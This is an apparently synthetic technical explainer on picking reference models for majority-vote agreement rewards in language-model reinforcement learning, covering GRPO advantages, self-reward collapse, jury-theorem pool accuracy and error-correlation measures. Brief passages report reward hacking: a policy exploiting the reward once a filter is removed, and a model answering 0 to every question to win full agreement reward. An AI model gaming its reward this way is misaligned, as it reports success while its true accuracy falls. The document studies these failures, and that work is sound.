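# Choosing reference models for agreement rewards: family, size and checkpoint

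## How an agreement reward works and where the reference answers come from

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a rule scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily for mathematics, science and programming, because a short program can often check the final result.

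*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known use of an agreement reward. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known correct one. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

That rule needs an answer key, which costs money to write, and if the questions are hard enough, nobody knows the answers. An agreement reward replaces the key with the consensus answer from a set of model samples, called the pseudo-label. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. The model being trained is called the policy. A reference model is a model whose answers decide the policy's reward, and several reference models form a pool. The method is called self-rewarding when the pseudo-label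 comes from the policy's own samples.

### One training step

For a single question, a step runs like this:

1. The policy writes K separate responses. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. DeepSeek used K = 16.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. A vote over a set of sampled answers produces the pseudo-label. "Majority vote" is the usual name, though the winner is simply the most common answer and may fall well short of half.
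4. Each response gets a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether it matches the pseudo-label.
5. The training algorithm compares the K rewards with one another and adjusts the weights.

For the last step most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. Response i, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

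$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

and every token of the response carries that same number. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Two brakes limit the change: a cap on how far one update can usefully shift a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a saved copy of the model.

Papers on GRPO call that saved copy the "reference model", but training normally uses it only to keep the policy from changing too much. For agreement rewards, a reference model is one that helps decide which answer counts as correct.

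With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share p of the responses matches the pseudo-label, each match gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A rare match therefore gets a large positive advantage. If all K responses match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Partly for this reason, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard questions in *SeRL* on which the policy's answers agree too much or too little. When they removed this filter, the policy began to exploit the reward.

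### The policy's own vote

The simplest source of a pseudo-label is the policy itself. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question from the policy, takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and uses 32 of the responses in the GRPO update. It repeats the vote at every step, so the labels can improve as the policy does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, improved its AIME 2024 score from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on the contest questions without their answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes much the same loop, called Self-Rewarded Training, and states that the vote must be more accurate than a single response at each round for the loop to work.

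The trouble is that the vote returns whatever answer the policy already gives most often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what follows. Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Optimising fully against that one vote would raise the probability to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

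With β = 1, an answer with 40% probability would rise to 64%, and to 83% after another round. A real update moves only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that training drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Sampling more responses does not correct a majority-vote label when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this case from an unlucky sample, which more responses can correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gets it right 40% of the time. By their bound, a majority vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 samples and more than 99% of the time with 257.

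However, self-rewarding is less harmful than it seems from looking at one question at a time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that an update adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions, and that at practical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. In the first batch of one run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Self-voting is dangerous mainly where the policy keeps making the same kind of mistake, because mistakes that follow a common pattern do not cancel, as mistakes peculiar to one question do. Flipping about 20% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the expected update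 and the true one to 0.29.

### Another model's vote

Using a reference model changes only step 3, where the vote is now taken over the reference's answers. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models side by side. Each model answers every question 12 times and is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer, so neither model's answers count toward its own pseudo-label.

Their analysis shows that taking the vote away from the policy and giving it to another model helps only if that model is accurate enough. The analysis covers a single question, treats all wrong answers as one, and assumes independent samples. A policy that learns from its own vote ends up always right if it starts out right more than half the time, and always wrong if it starts below half. Two models that learn from each other's votes both end up right if their starting probabilities of being right add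 up to more than 1, and both wrong if the sum is less than 1. A model at 0.9 can therefore bring a partner at 0.2 to the correct answer, but a model at 0.6, which would have reached the correct answer alone, ends up wrong with the same partner.

### Collapse

Collapse is a lasting fall in the policy's true accuracy during training while the agreement reward stays high or rises. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions with its own majority vote as the reward, and by step 846 it was giving 0 as the final answer to every question. In one response it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and then answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the maximum reward of 1.0.

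The advantage formula makes this state hard to leave, because when every response gives the answer 0, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. An outside vote for 68.4 would not help at that point, since every response would get a reward of 0 and the advantages would still be zero. The reward curve would at least drop sharply, whereas under the policy's own vote it shows complete success. A reference model has to influence training earlier, while some of the policy's samples are still correct.

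### One question, eight answers

Suppose the policy answers the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" eight times. The correct answer is 24. The policy answers 24 twice, 6 three times (it multiplied the exponents in 2³ · 3² · 5 without adding 1 to each), and 22, 23 and 12 once each. A vote over these responses makes 6 the pseudo-label. A vote over a reference model's responses might instead give 24, or another wrong answer, such as 22 or 20. The table shows the reward under each label, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

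| Final answer | Responses | Label 24 (correct) | Label 6 (own vote) | Label 22 | Label 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (0) |
| 6 | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.29) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (0) |
| 22 | 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.77) | 1 (+2.65) | 0 (0) |
| 23 | 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (0) |
| 12 | 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (0) |
| Responses with the right reward | | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

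Pseudo-label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct, and by this measure 6, 22 and 20 are equally bad. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the reward the true answer would have given them, and it differs among the three. When the pseudo-label is wrong, a response that makes a different mistake still correctly gets 0. Only correct responses and those that repeat the label's mistake get the wrong reward.

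When the policy's own vote is wrong, no other wrong label can give lower reward accuracy, because the vote picks the most common wrong answer among the policy's responses. A reference model that makes different mistakes tends to give a rarer answer, or one the policy never gave, which lowers reward accuracy less. Wrong agreement, where both models give the same wrong answer, therefore does the most damage.

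Zuo and colleagues call these correct zeros a "Lucky Hit" and use them to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. The policy's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks, though, because a policy that is right about 13% of the time would get a reward accuracy of about 87% from labels that matched none of its responses, and such labels produce no learning. The column for label 22 shows another weakness of the measure. Five of the eight rewards are right, but the one response that GRPO pushes up is wrong, and it pushes down both correct responses along with the other wrong ones. Reward accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the pseudo-label accuracy and the policy's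 own accuracy.

### The choices to make

If the policy doesn't vote on the reference answers, one or more other models must. A reference model can come from the policy's own model family or from another, such as Meta's Llama for a Qwen policy. A family is one developer's line of models with a common architecture, pretraining data and training recipe. The reference model can be smaller than the policy, the same size or larger. It can also be another checkpoint (a saved set of weights) descended from the same base model. There can be one reference model or several. A reference model's weights can stay fixed or change while the policy trains, in one of three ways.

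A frozen reference never changes, so one can collect its votes on a fixed set of questions once, before training starts. This arrangement takes the least compute, but the labels may become less useful as the policy changes. Wilson and colleagues tried labels from a frozen copy of the policy's own starting point and found them nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but the frozen labels produced far less of the update that true answers would have given.

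A moving-average reference follows the policy at a distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, update it at every step by the rule

$$\text{reference} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot \text{reference} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{policy}$$

where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows during training, so that the reference follows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They save memory by giving the vote to the saved copy that GRPO already keeps as an anchor, so in their method the two meanings of "reference model" coincide.

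A co-trained reference learns alongside the policy, from its own rewards, as in the paired training of Yang and colleagues. It can improve without becoming a copy of the policy, but training two models takes twice the parameters and computation of training one model on its own vote.

All of these choices involve a conflict between competence and independence, because candidates that have one often lack the other. A good reference is right often enough to move the policy toward correct answers, and its mistakes differ from those of the policy and the other references. A recent checkpoint of the policy is about as capable as the policy but probably shares its misconceptions. A model from another developer has a different training history and may make different mistakes, but it may also be weaker at the subject. A larger model from the same family should be more accurate, but it learned from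 much the same data, so its remaining mistakes may be the same as the policy's. A developer training the strongest model available has only weaker outside models to choose from.

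## What accuracy and shared error each contribute to a pool's answer

A developer choosing between a more accurate reference model and a more independent one needs to know how much accuracy a given gain in independence is worth. Voting theory can provide a way to calculate this, but the classical version assumes that voters err independently. Language models don't, so the main task is to correct that assumption.

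### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published a 495-page *Essai* on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe its aim as giving people enough assurance that a jury's verdict or an election result is correct. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and each of M voters (an odd number) picks the right one with probability a, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

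$$\sum_{c=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{c}\, a^c (1-a)^{M-c}$$

For three voters the sum is 3a² − 2a³, so if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Adding voters moves the majority's accuracy toward 100% if a is above one half and toward zero if a is below one half.

According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet repeatedly ranked voter competence above every other feature of a voting process. The *Essai* also considers voters of unequal competence and voters who influence one another. Ladha's *Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting* (1991) extended Condorcet's jury theorem to correlated votes, and *Condorcet Jury Theorem: The Dependent Case* (2008) combined unequal competence and correlated votes in one model.

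Language models' errors can be correlated even when each model answers in isolation, because the models may fail on the same hard questions.

### Two models

For two models, the contributions of accuracy and correlation separate exactly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both are wrong as

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho \sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\,\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

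where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates and ρ is the error correlation. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with ρ = 0.52, are both wrong on 19.9% of questions: 9 points come from the error rates alone and 10.9 from the correlation. Lowering ρ to 0.47 would remove about one point. Making both models 1.3 points more accurate would do the same.

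### Three or more models

A vote needs at least three members, and pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how often three models fail together. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) addresses this with a formula that has four inputs: the members' mean accuracy a, their mean pairwise error correlation ρ, the pool size M, and the probability s that a wrong model gives the same wrong answer other wrong models tend to give.

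The derivation starts from difficulty. Each question has its own value p, the chance that a member of the pool answers it correctly. Liu draws p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(ak,\ (1-a)k\big), \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Once p is fixed, the members answer independently, so all of their correlation comes from facing the same p. The covariance between two members' errors therefore equals the variance of p, which for this distribution is a(1−a)/(k+1). Each member's error has variance a(1−a), so the correlation is 1/(k+1). Setting this equal to ρ gives k = 1/ρ − 1. As ρ approaches 0, all questions become equally hard and the members' errors become independent, as Condorcet assumed. As ρ approaches 1, the members either all get a question right or all get it wrong.

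Averaging over p then gives a Beta-Binomial distribution for C, the number of correct members:

$$\Pr[C=c] = \binom{M}{c}\, \frac{B\big(c+ak,\ M-c+(1-a)k\big)}{B\big(ak,\ (1-a)k\big)}$$

where B is the Beta function. The table applies this to three models with a mean accuracy of 0.70. The nonzero correlations are averages that Liu measured for repeated samples of one model (0.68), models from one family (0.52) and models from different families (0.47).

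| Correct members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.47 | ρ = 0.52 | ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 19.1% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% | 20.2% |

Voting can make a difference only in the two middle rows, which hold 63% of the questions if errors are independent and about 30% at ρ = 0.52. Between those two cases, the share of questions that all three models get wrong rises from 2.7% to 15.5%.

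The last step concerns what the wrong models say. If one model is right and two are wrong, the result depends on whether the two wrong ones agree. Liu assumes that a wrong model gives the common wrong answer with probability s and otherwise gives an answer that no other model gives. In the earlier question about the divisors of 360, the common wrong answer might be 6, and 23 would be a stray. The correct answer wins if at least one model gives it and no more models give the common wrong one:

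$$\text{Accuracy} = \sum_{c=1}^{M} \Pr[C=c]\ \Pr[A \le c], \qquad A \sim \text{Binomial}(M-c,\ s)$$

For three models this reduces to Pr[C=3] + Pr[C=2] + (1−s²) Pr[C=1]. This is the pool's pseudo-label accuracy if ties go to the correct answer, which is a generous assumption because the correct answer isn't available to break ties in a real vote.

### What a fall in correlation is worth

The next table gives the pool's accuracy, again for three models with a mean accuracy of 0.70. The last column shows how far that mean would have to fall to cancel the benefit of lowering ρ from 0.52 to 0.47, which is roughly the difference between using one model family and using several.

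| Wrong answers | ρ = 0.68 | ρ = 0.52 | ρ = 0.47 | Accuracy loss that cancels 0.52 → 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coincide (s = 1) | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.3 points |
| Half go to the common one (s = 0.5) | 0.775 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 1.5 points |
| All scatter (s = 0) | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 2.1 points |
| All scatter, ties broken at random | 0.736 | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.7 points |

The first row is bleak. When all wrong answers coincide, the accuracy of a three-model pool simplifies to

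$$a + a(1-a)(2a-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

When the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), voting adds 8.4 points to a single model's 70% accuracy, which is Condorcet's result. It adds only 1.3 points at ρ = 0.52 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.47. Lowering the correlation from 0.52 to 0.47 therefore gains 0.3 points, so a developer who gave up half a point of mean accuracy to do it would end up with a worse pool.

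Diversity helps more when wrong answers are scattered. A fall in ρ from 0.52 to 0.47 then offsets a loss of about 2 points in mean accuracy, though only 0.7 points if ties are broken at random. Even 2 points is a small margin, since candidate reference models can easily differ in accuracy by more than that.

Whether wrong answers coincide or scatter affects the pool's accuracy more than a modest difference in ρ does. At ρ = 0.52, going from coinciding to scattered wrong answers raises accuracy by 13 points, or by 4 if ties are broken at random. The small fall in correlation adds at most 1.4 points.

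Scatter is also easier to take advantage of than these averages suggest, because a training program can detect a three-way split and skip the question. At ρ = 0.52, at least two of the three models are right on 71.3% of questions, whatever the value of s. On the other 28.7%, the pool produces a wrong label with two or three votes behind it if all the wrong answers coincide. In the ideal case where they all scatter, the pool splits three ways on every one of these questions, so skipping them leaves only correct labels.

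True-or-false questions are the opposite extreme, because two wrong models have to give the same answer. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge such claims and used simple linear classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, twice the fall in the worked example. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family was a poor guide to which pairs would share few errors.

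Shared error can be nearly as bad on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### The shared-error floor

Some wrong labels leave no trace of disagreement. The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which the whole pool gives the same wrong answer. In Liu's model this requires all M members to be wrong and all of them to land on the common wrong answer:

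$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

The product is the probability that every member is wrong. For three models with a = 0.70 and ρ = 0.52, it is 0.3 × 0.664 × 0.779 = 0.155. The floor is 15.5% if s = 1 and 1.9% if s = 0.5, because halving s divides the floor by eight. Lowering ρ to 0.47 reduces the floor by only 9%.

Assuming a single common wrong answer is too simple for tests where several wrong answers compete. For these, Liu gives each wrong answer its own probability $s_j$ and replaces $s^M$ with $\sum_j s_j^M$. With three models, one wrong answer that accounts for 80% of the errors contributes a factor of 0.51, whereas two that account for 40% each contribute 0.13 between them.

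### How well the formula predicts real votes

Liu tested the formula on four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once. Liu measured accuracy, correlation and the spread of wrong answers on each benchmark, put these measurements into the version of the formula with several common wrong answers, and compared its output with the actual votes.

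| Benchmark | Questions | Vote accuracy: measured / predicted | Floor: measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 0.973 / 0.975 | 0.014 / 0.010 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 0.956 / 0.959 | 0.004 / 0.006 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 0.734 / 0.759 | 0.040 / 0.022 |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 0.700 / 0.756 | 0.000 / 0.011 |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 0.433 / 0.531 | 0.000 / 0.016 |
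| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 0.369 / 0.381 | 0.030 / 0.030 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option general knowledge) | 1,000 | 0.458 / 0.461 | 0.143 / 0.155 |

The mean absolute error is 0.028 for accuracy and 0.009 for the floor. A simpler version that allows only one common wrong answer has errors of 0.055 and 0.046. Most of that error comes from MMLU-Pro, where this version predicts a floor of 0.411 against a measured 0.143.

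The largest errors are on AIME, where the predictions were too high by 6 points in 2024 and 10 in 2025, or about two and three of the 30 questions. Liu attributes these errors to small samples and to representing all difficulty with one variable, and both results fall within the formula's 90% intervals. The tie rule may also have contributed, since awarding ties to the correct answer would raise the predictions, and all seven accuracy predictions are too high. However, the formula's AIME-2024 prediction was too low for a second panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. It predicted 0.791, and the vote scored 0.900.

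Liu calls the law "parameter-free" because nothing in it is tuned to match the vote. The law still needs an answer key, since a, ρ and s all depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions from the same subject are enough. The spread of wrong answers seems to carry over between subjects, since taking it from the other six benchmarks left the mean error at 0.024. A developer without labels can run the vote but can't use the formula to predict how good it will be.

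Measured values of s can also overstate shared error. Liu defines s as the share of wrong answers that fall in the most common wrong group. When only one of four models errs, its answer is automatically the most common wrong one. This probably explains why the most common wrong answer accounts for 94% of errors on easy GSM8K and 49% on GPQA, although GPQA has the higher floor.

Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and significant in science. MATH-500 and AIME fit that description, but OlympiadBench's floor of 4% is higher than GPQA's 3%. The 3% is a share of all 198 GPQA questions, so it understates how often a unanimous answer is wrong. The four models were unanimous on only 26 questions, and 6 of those 26 answers counted as wrong.

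Liu went through all six. Two were grading mistakes, where the models had given the right answer in a different format. In a third, all four models reported an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ. The other three look more like true shared errors. In one, every model used the same method to count a particle's revolutions in a synchrocyclotron and got 2,500, while the key has 3,536. Grading faults that affect every model also inflate ρ, and vote accuracies of 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro are low for models this strong. Some of the shared error in these figures may therefore come from grading faults.

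### Different models at the same accuracy

A pool of different models might beat repeated samples from one model simply because it includes better models. Liu controlled for this by drawing both kinds of pool from the same four models. For the single-model pools, Liu sampled one model two, three or four times, took the vote, and averaged the results over the four models. For the mixed pools, Liu took one answer from each of two, three or four different models. Mean member accuracy was therefore the same for both kinds.

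On AIME-2024, pools of different models beat repeated samples from one model by 13.3 points with two answers, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. This contrast fits the formula, because mixing models reduced the correlation most on AIME-2024, from 0.76 to 0.41. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.56 on AIME-2025 and from 0.60 to 0.46 on GPQA.

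The AIME-2024 result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The 16.7-point gain is only five questions. The 13.3-point gain with two answers is also odd, because if a coin toss settles ties, a two-member vote is exactly as accurate as its average member, however correlated the errors are. That gain must come from the tie-breaking, chance or an imperfect match in accuracy, any of which could also have helped the larger pools.

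Liu also compared many panels drawn from the available models. Panels with less correlated errors gained more over their best member, and the strength of this relationship ranged from a correlation of 0.32 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark. This supports the direction of the effect without relying on 30 questions, but it doesn't control for accuracy as well.

Mixed pools had one disadvantage on AIME-2024, where their level of agreement predicted whether the chosen answer was correct less reliably than agreement among samples of one model did. A program that uses agreement to decide which questions to keep would therefore choose them less reliably with a mixed pool.

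### Averages and votes

Machine-learning researchers often justify diverse ensembles with a result from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. It concerns networks that output numbers, which the ensemble averages. If f is the true value, $V_i$ is the output of network i, $w_i$ is its weight (the weights sum to 1) and $\bar V$ is the weighted average, then

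$$(f-\bar V)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f-V_i)^2 - \sum_i w_i (V_i-\bar V)^2$$

An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their ambiguity, which is Krogh and Vedelsby's term for the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's output. Suppose the true value is 10 and three equally weighted networks output 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The ensemble outputs their mean, 11. Their ambiguity is 6, so the ensemble's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

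This guarantees that the ensemble never does worse than its average member, and it lets anyone measure the ambiguity without labels. Neither holds for a vote on final answers. Answers such as 24 and 6 have no useful average, and a dissenting model may be correcting the majority or may just be wrong. A vote can do worse than its average member, as in the formula for coinciding wrong answers, where a mean accuracy of 0.40 with ρ = 0.47 gives a pool accuracy of 0.391.

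Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low ambiguity doesn't guarantee low error, because networks with the same bias agree with one another. This warning does carry over to voting, where the same problem appears as the shared-error floor.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original jury theorem requires voters who are equally competent, are each right more often than wrong, vote independently, and choose exactly one of two options. Reference models don't meet most of these conditions, though one of the violations is helpful.

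Open-ended questions have many possible answers, so a correct answer can win without a majority. If no two wrong answers match and ties are broken at random, the pool with a mean accuracy of 0.40 and ρ = 0.47 votes correctly 46% of the time, more often than its average member. This matters for hard training questions, where Condorcet's two-option theorem would imply that voting lowers accuracy.

The assumption that the models are equally competent fails badly. When Liu removed one model at a time from the four-model pool, accuracy on AIME-2024 ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, depending on the model removed. The formula uses only the mean accuracy, and Liu concedes that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength.

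The assumption that models err independently also fails, even for stronger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for a shared developer. A developer therefore can't adjust a and s independently, because replacing a weak reference with a strong one may raise both. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provides about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

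The formula only partly corrects the independence assumption, because it assumes that one difficulty value per question explains all the correlation. For two models, this assumption introduces no error, and the Beta distribution reproduces the exact result of Gorbett and colleagues. For three or more, very different pools can have the same average ρ. Every member might share a few errors, or two members might be near copies while the third is independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that in panels of judges, errors that most members share affect the vote differently from errors concentrated in a small group, and that the two patterns call for different voting rules. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that when models approve or reject cases, the correlation between their errors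 can differ between good and bad cases.

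## How similar the mistakes of two models are

The formula for a pool's accuracy uses the models' error correlation and the spread of their wrong answers. To measure these for two models, researchers give both the same questions and mark the answers against a key. Each question then falls into one of four cells. The table shows an invented result for 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

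| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 14 |
| A wrong | 10 | 26 |

A's accuracy is 64% and B's is 60%. Suppose that on 13 of the 26 questions they both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option. Yang and colleagues use four measures, all of which come from counts like these:

- Complementarity is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, here 14 + 10 = 24%. On these questions one model could correct the other.
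- Oracle accuracy is the share that at least one model gets right, here 74%. No method of choosing between the two answers can do better.
- Wrong agreement is the share on which both give the same wrong answer, here 13%.
- Cohen's κ measures how much more often than chance the models are right together or wrong together.

If o is the observed share of questions in the two "together" cells and e is the share that independent errors would produce, then

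$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

Here o = 0.76 and e = 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528, so κ = 0.49. A κ of 0 means the models' errors are independent, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

The error correlation ρ for this table is also 0.49. ρ and κ are equal when the models are equally accurate. When accuracies differ and errors are positively correlated, κ is lower, but usually only slightly.

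Unequal accuracy also limits how high ρ can be. If one model is wrong on 4% of questions and another on 8%, ρ can't exceed 0.69, even if the weaker model makes every error that the stronger one makes. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ divided by the highest value that the two error rates allow.

### Counting which wrong answer

Neither κ nor ρ takes any account of what the wrong answers are. Two models that are always wrong, but never in the same way, count as perfectly similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fix this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as κ, but the observed and expected terms now refer to the answers themselves:

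$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{obs} = \text{mean over questions of } \sum_i p_1(i)\,p_2(i)$$

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \text{mean of } \frac{1}{n-1}$$

Here $p_1(i)$ is the probability the first model gives option i, $\bar p_1$ is the average probability it gives the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two models guessing at random among the wrong options pick the same one.

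If each model in the invented example puts all its probability on the option it chose, then $c_{obs}$ = 0.63, $c_{exp}$ = 0.432 and CAPA is 0.35. CAPA would be 0.58 if the models had chosen the same option on all 26 joint errors, and 0.12 if they had chosen different options on all of them. κ is 0.49 in all three cases.

Using probabilities also avoids exaggerating small differences between models. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. For agreement rewards, $c_{obs}$ is the average reward the policy would earn if the pseudo-label were one answer sampled from the reference model.

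### Twelve pairs of small models

Yang and colleagues measured their candidate models before any reinforcement learning. Each model answered 500 MATH problems once, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Pair | κ | Exactly one right | At least one right | Same wrong answer | Same answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Different families* | | | | | |
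| Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.31 | 32.8% | 53.0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2% | 63.0% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.38 | 31.2% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MiniCPM3-4B | 0.41 | 29.4% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4% | 71.4% | 1.8% | 6% |
| *Same family* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2% | 69.8% | 3.8% | 13% |
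| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 24.4% | 70.4% | 4.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 24.2% | 63.2% | 4.2% | 11% |
| *Same model, sampled twice* | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 24.6% | 62.0% | 3.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 24.0% | 66.4% | 5.0% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 22.0% | 62.6% | 4.4% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 19.0% | 74.6% | 5.2% | 20% |

Every pair from different families has a κ of 0.42 or less, and every other pair has 0.51 or more. A model of another size from the same family is barely more independent than a second sample from the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, κ falls only from 0.58 to 0.51 when the 3B model replaces the second sample. With 500 questions, each κ has a standard error of about 0.04, so even that difference is uncertain. Complementarity ranks the pairs in the same order, but it isn't separate evidence, because it is calculated from the same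 four cells and its correlation with κ across the twelve pairs is −0.98.

Family predicts wrong agreement, which damages the reward most, much less well. Qwen2.5-3B gives the same wrong answer as MiniCPM3-4B on 4.4% of the problems, as often as two of its own samples share a wrong answer. Only the Llama models clearly reduce this rate. Two samples from Llama-3.1-8B also rarely match when both are wrong, so part of the reduction may come from Llama's errors being more varied in general.

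Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini are the most independent pair, with the lowest κ, but they also have the lowest oracle accuracy because both are weak at these problems. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B have the highest oracle accuracy.

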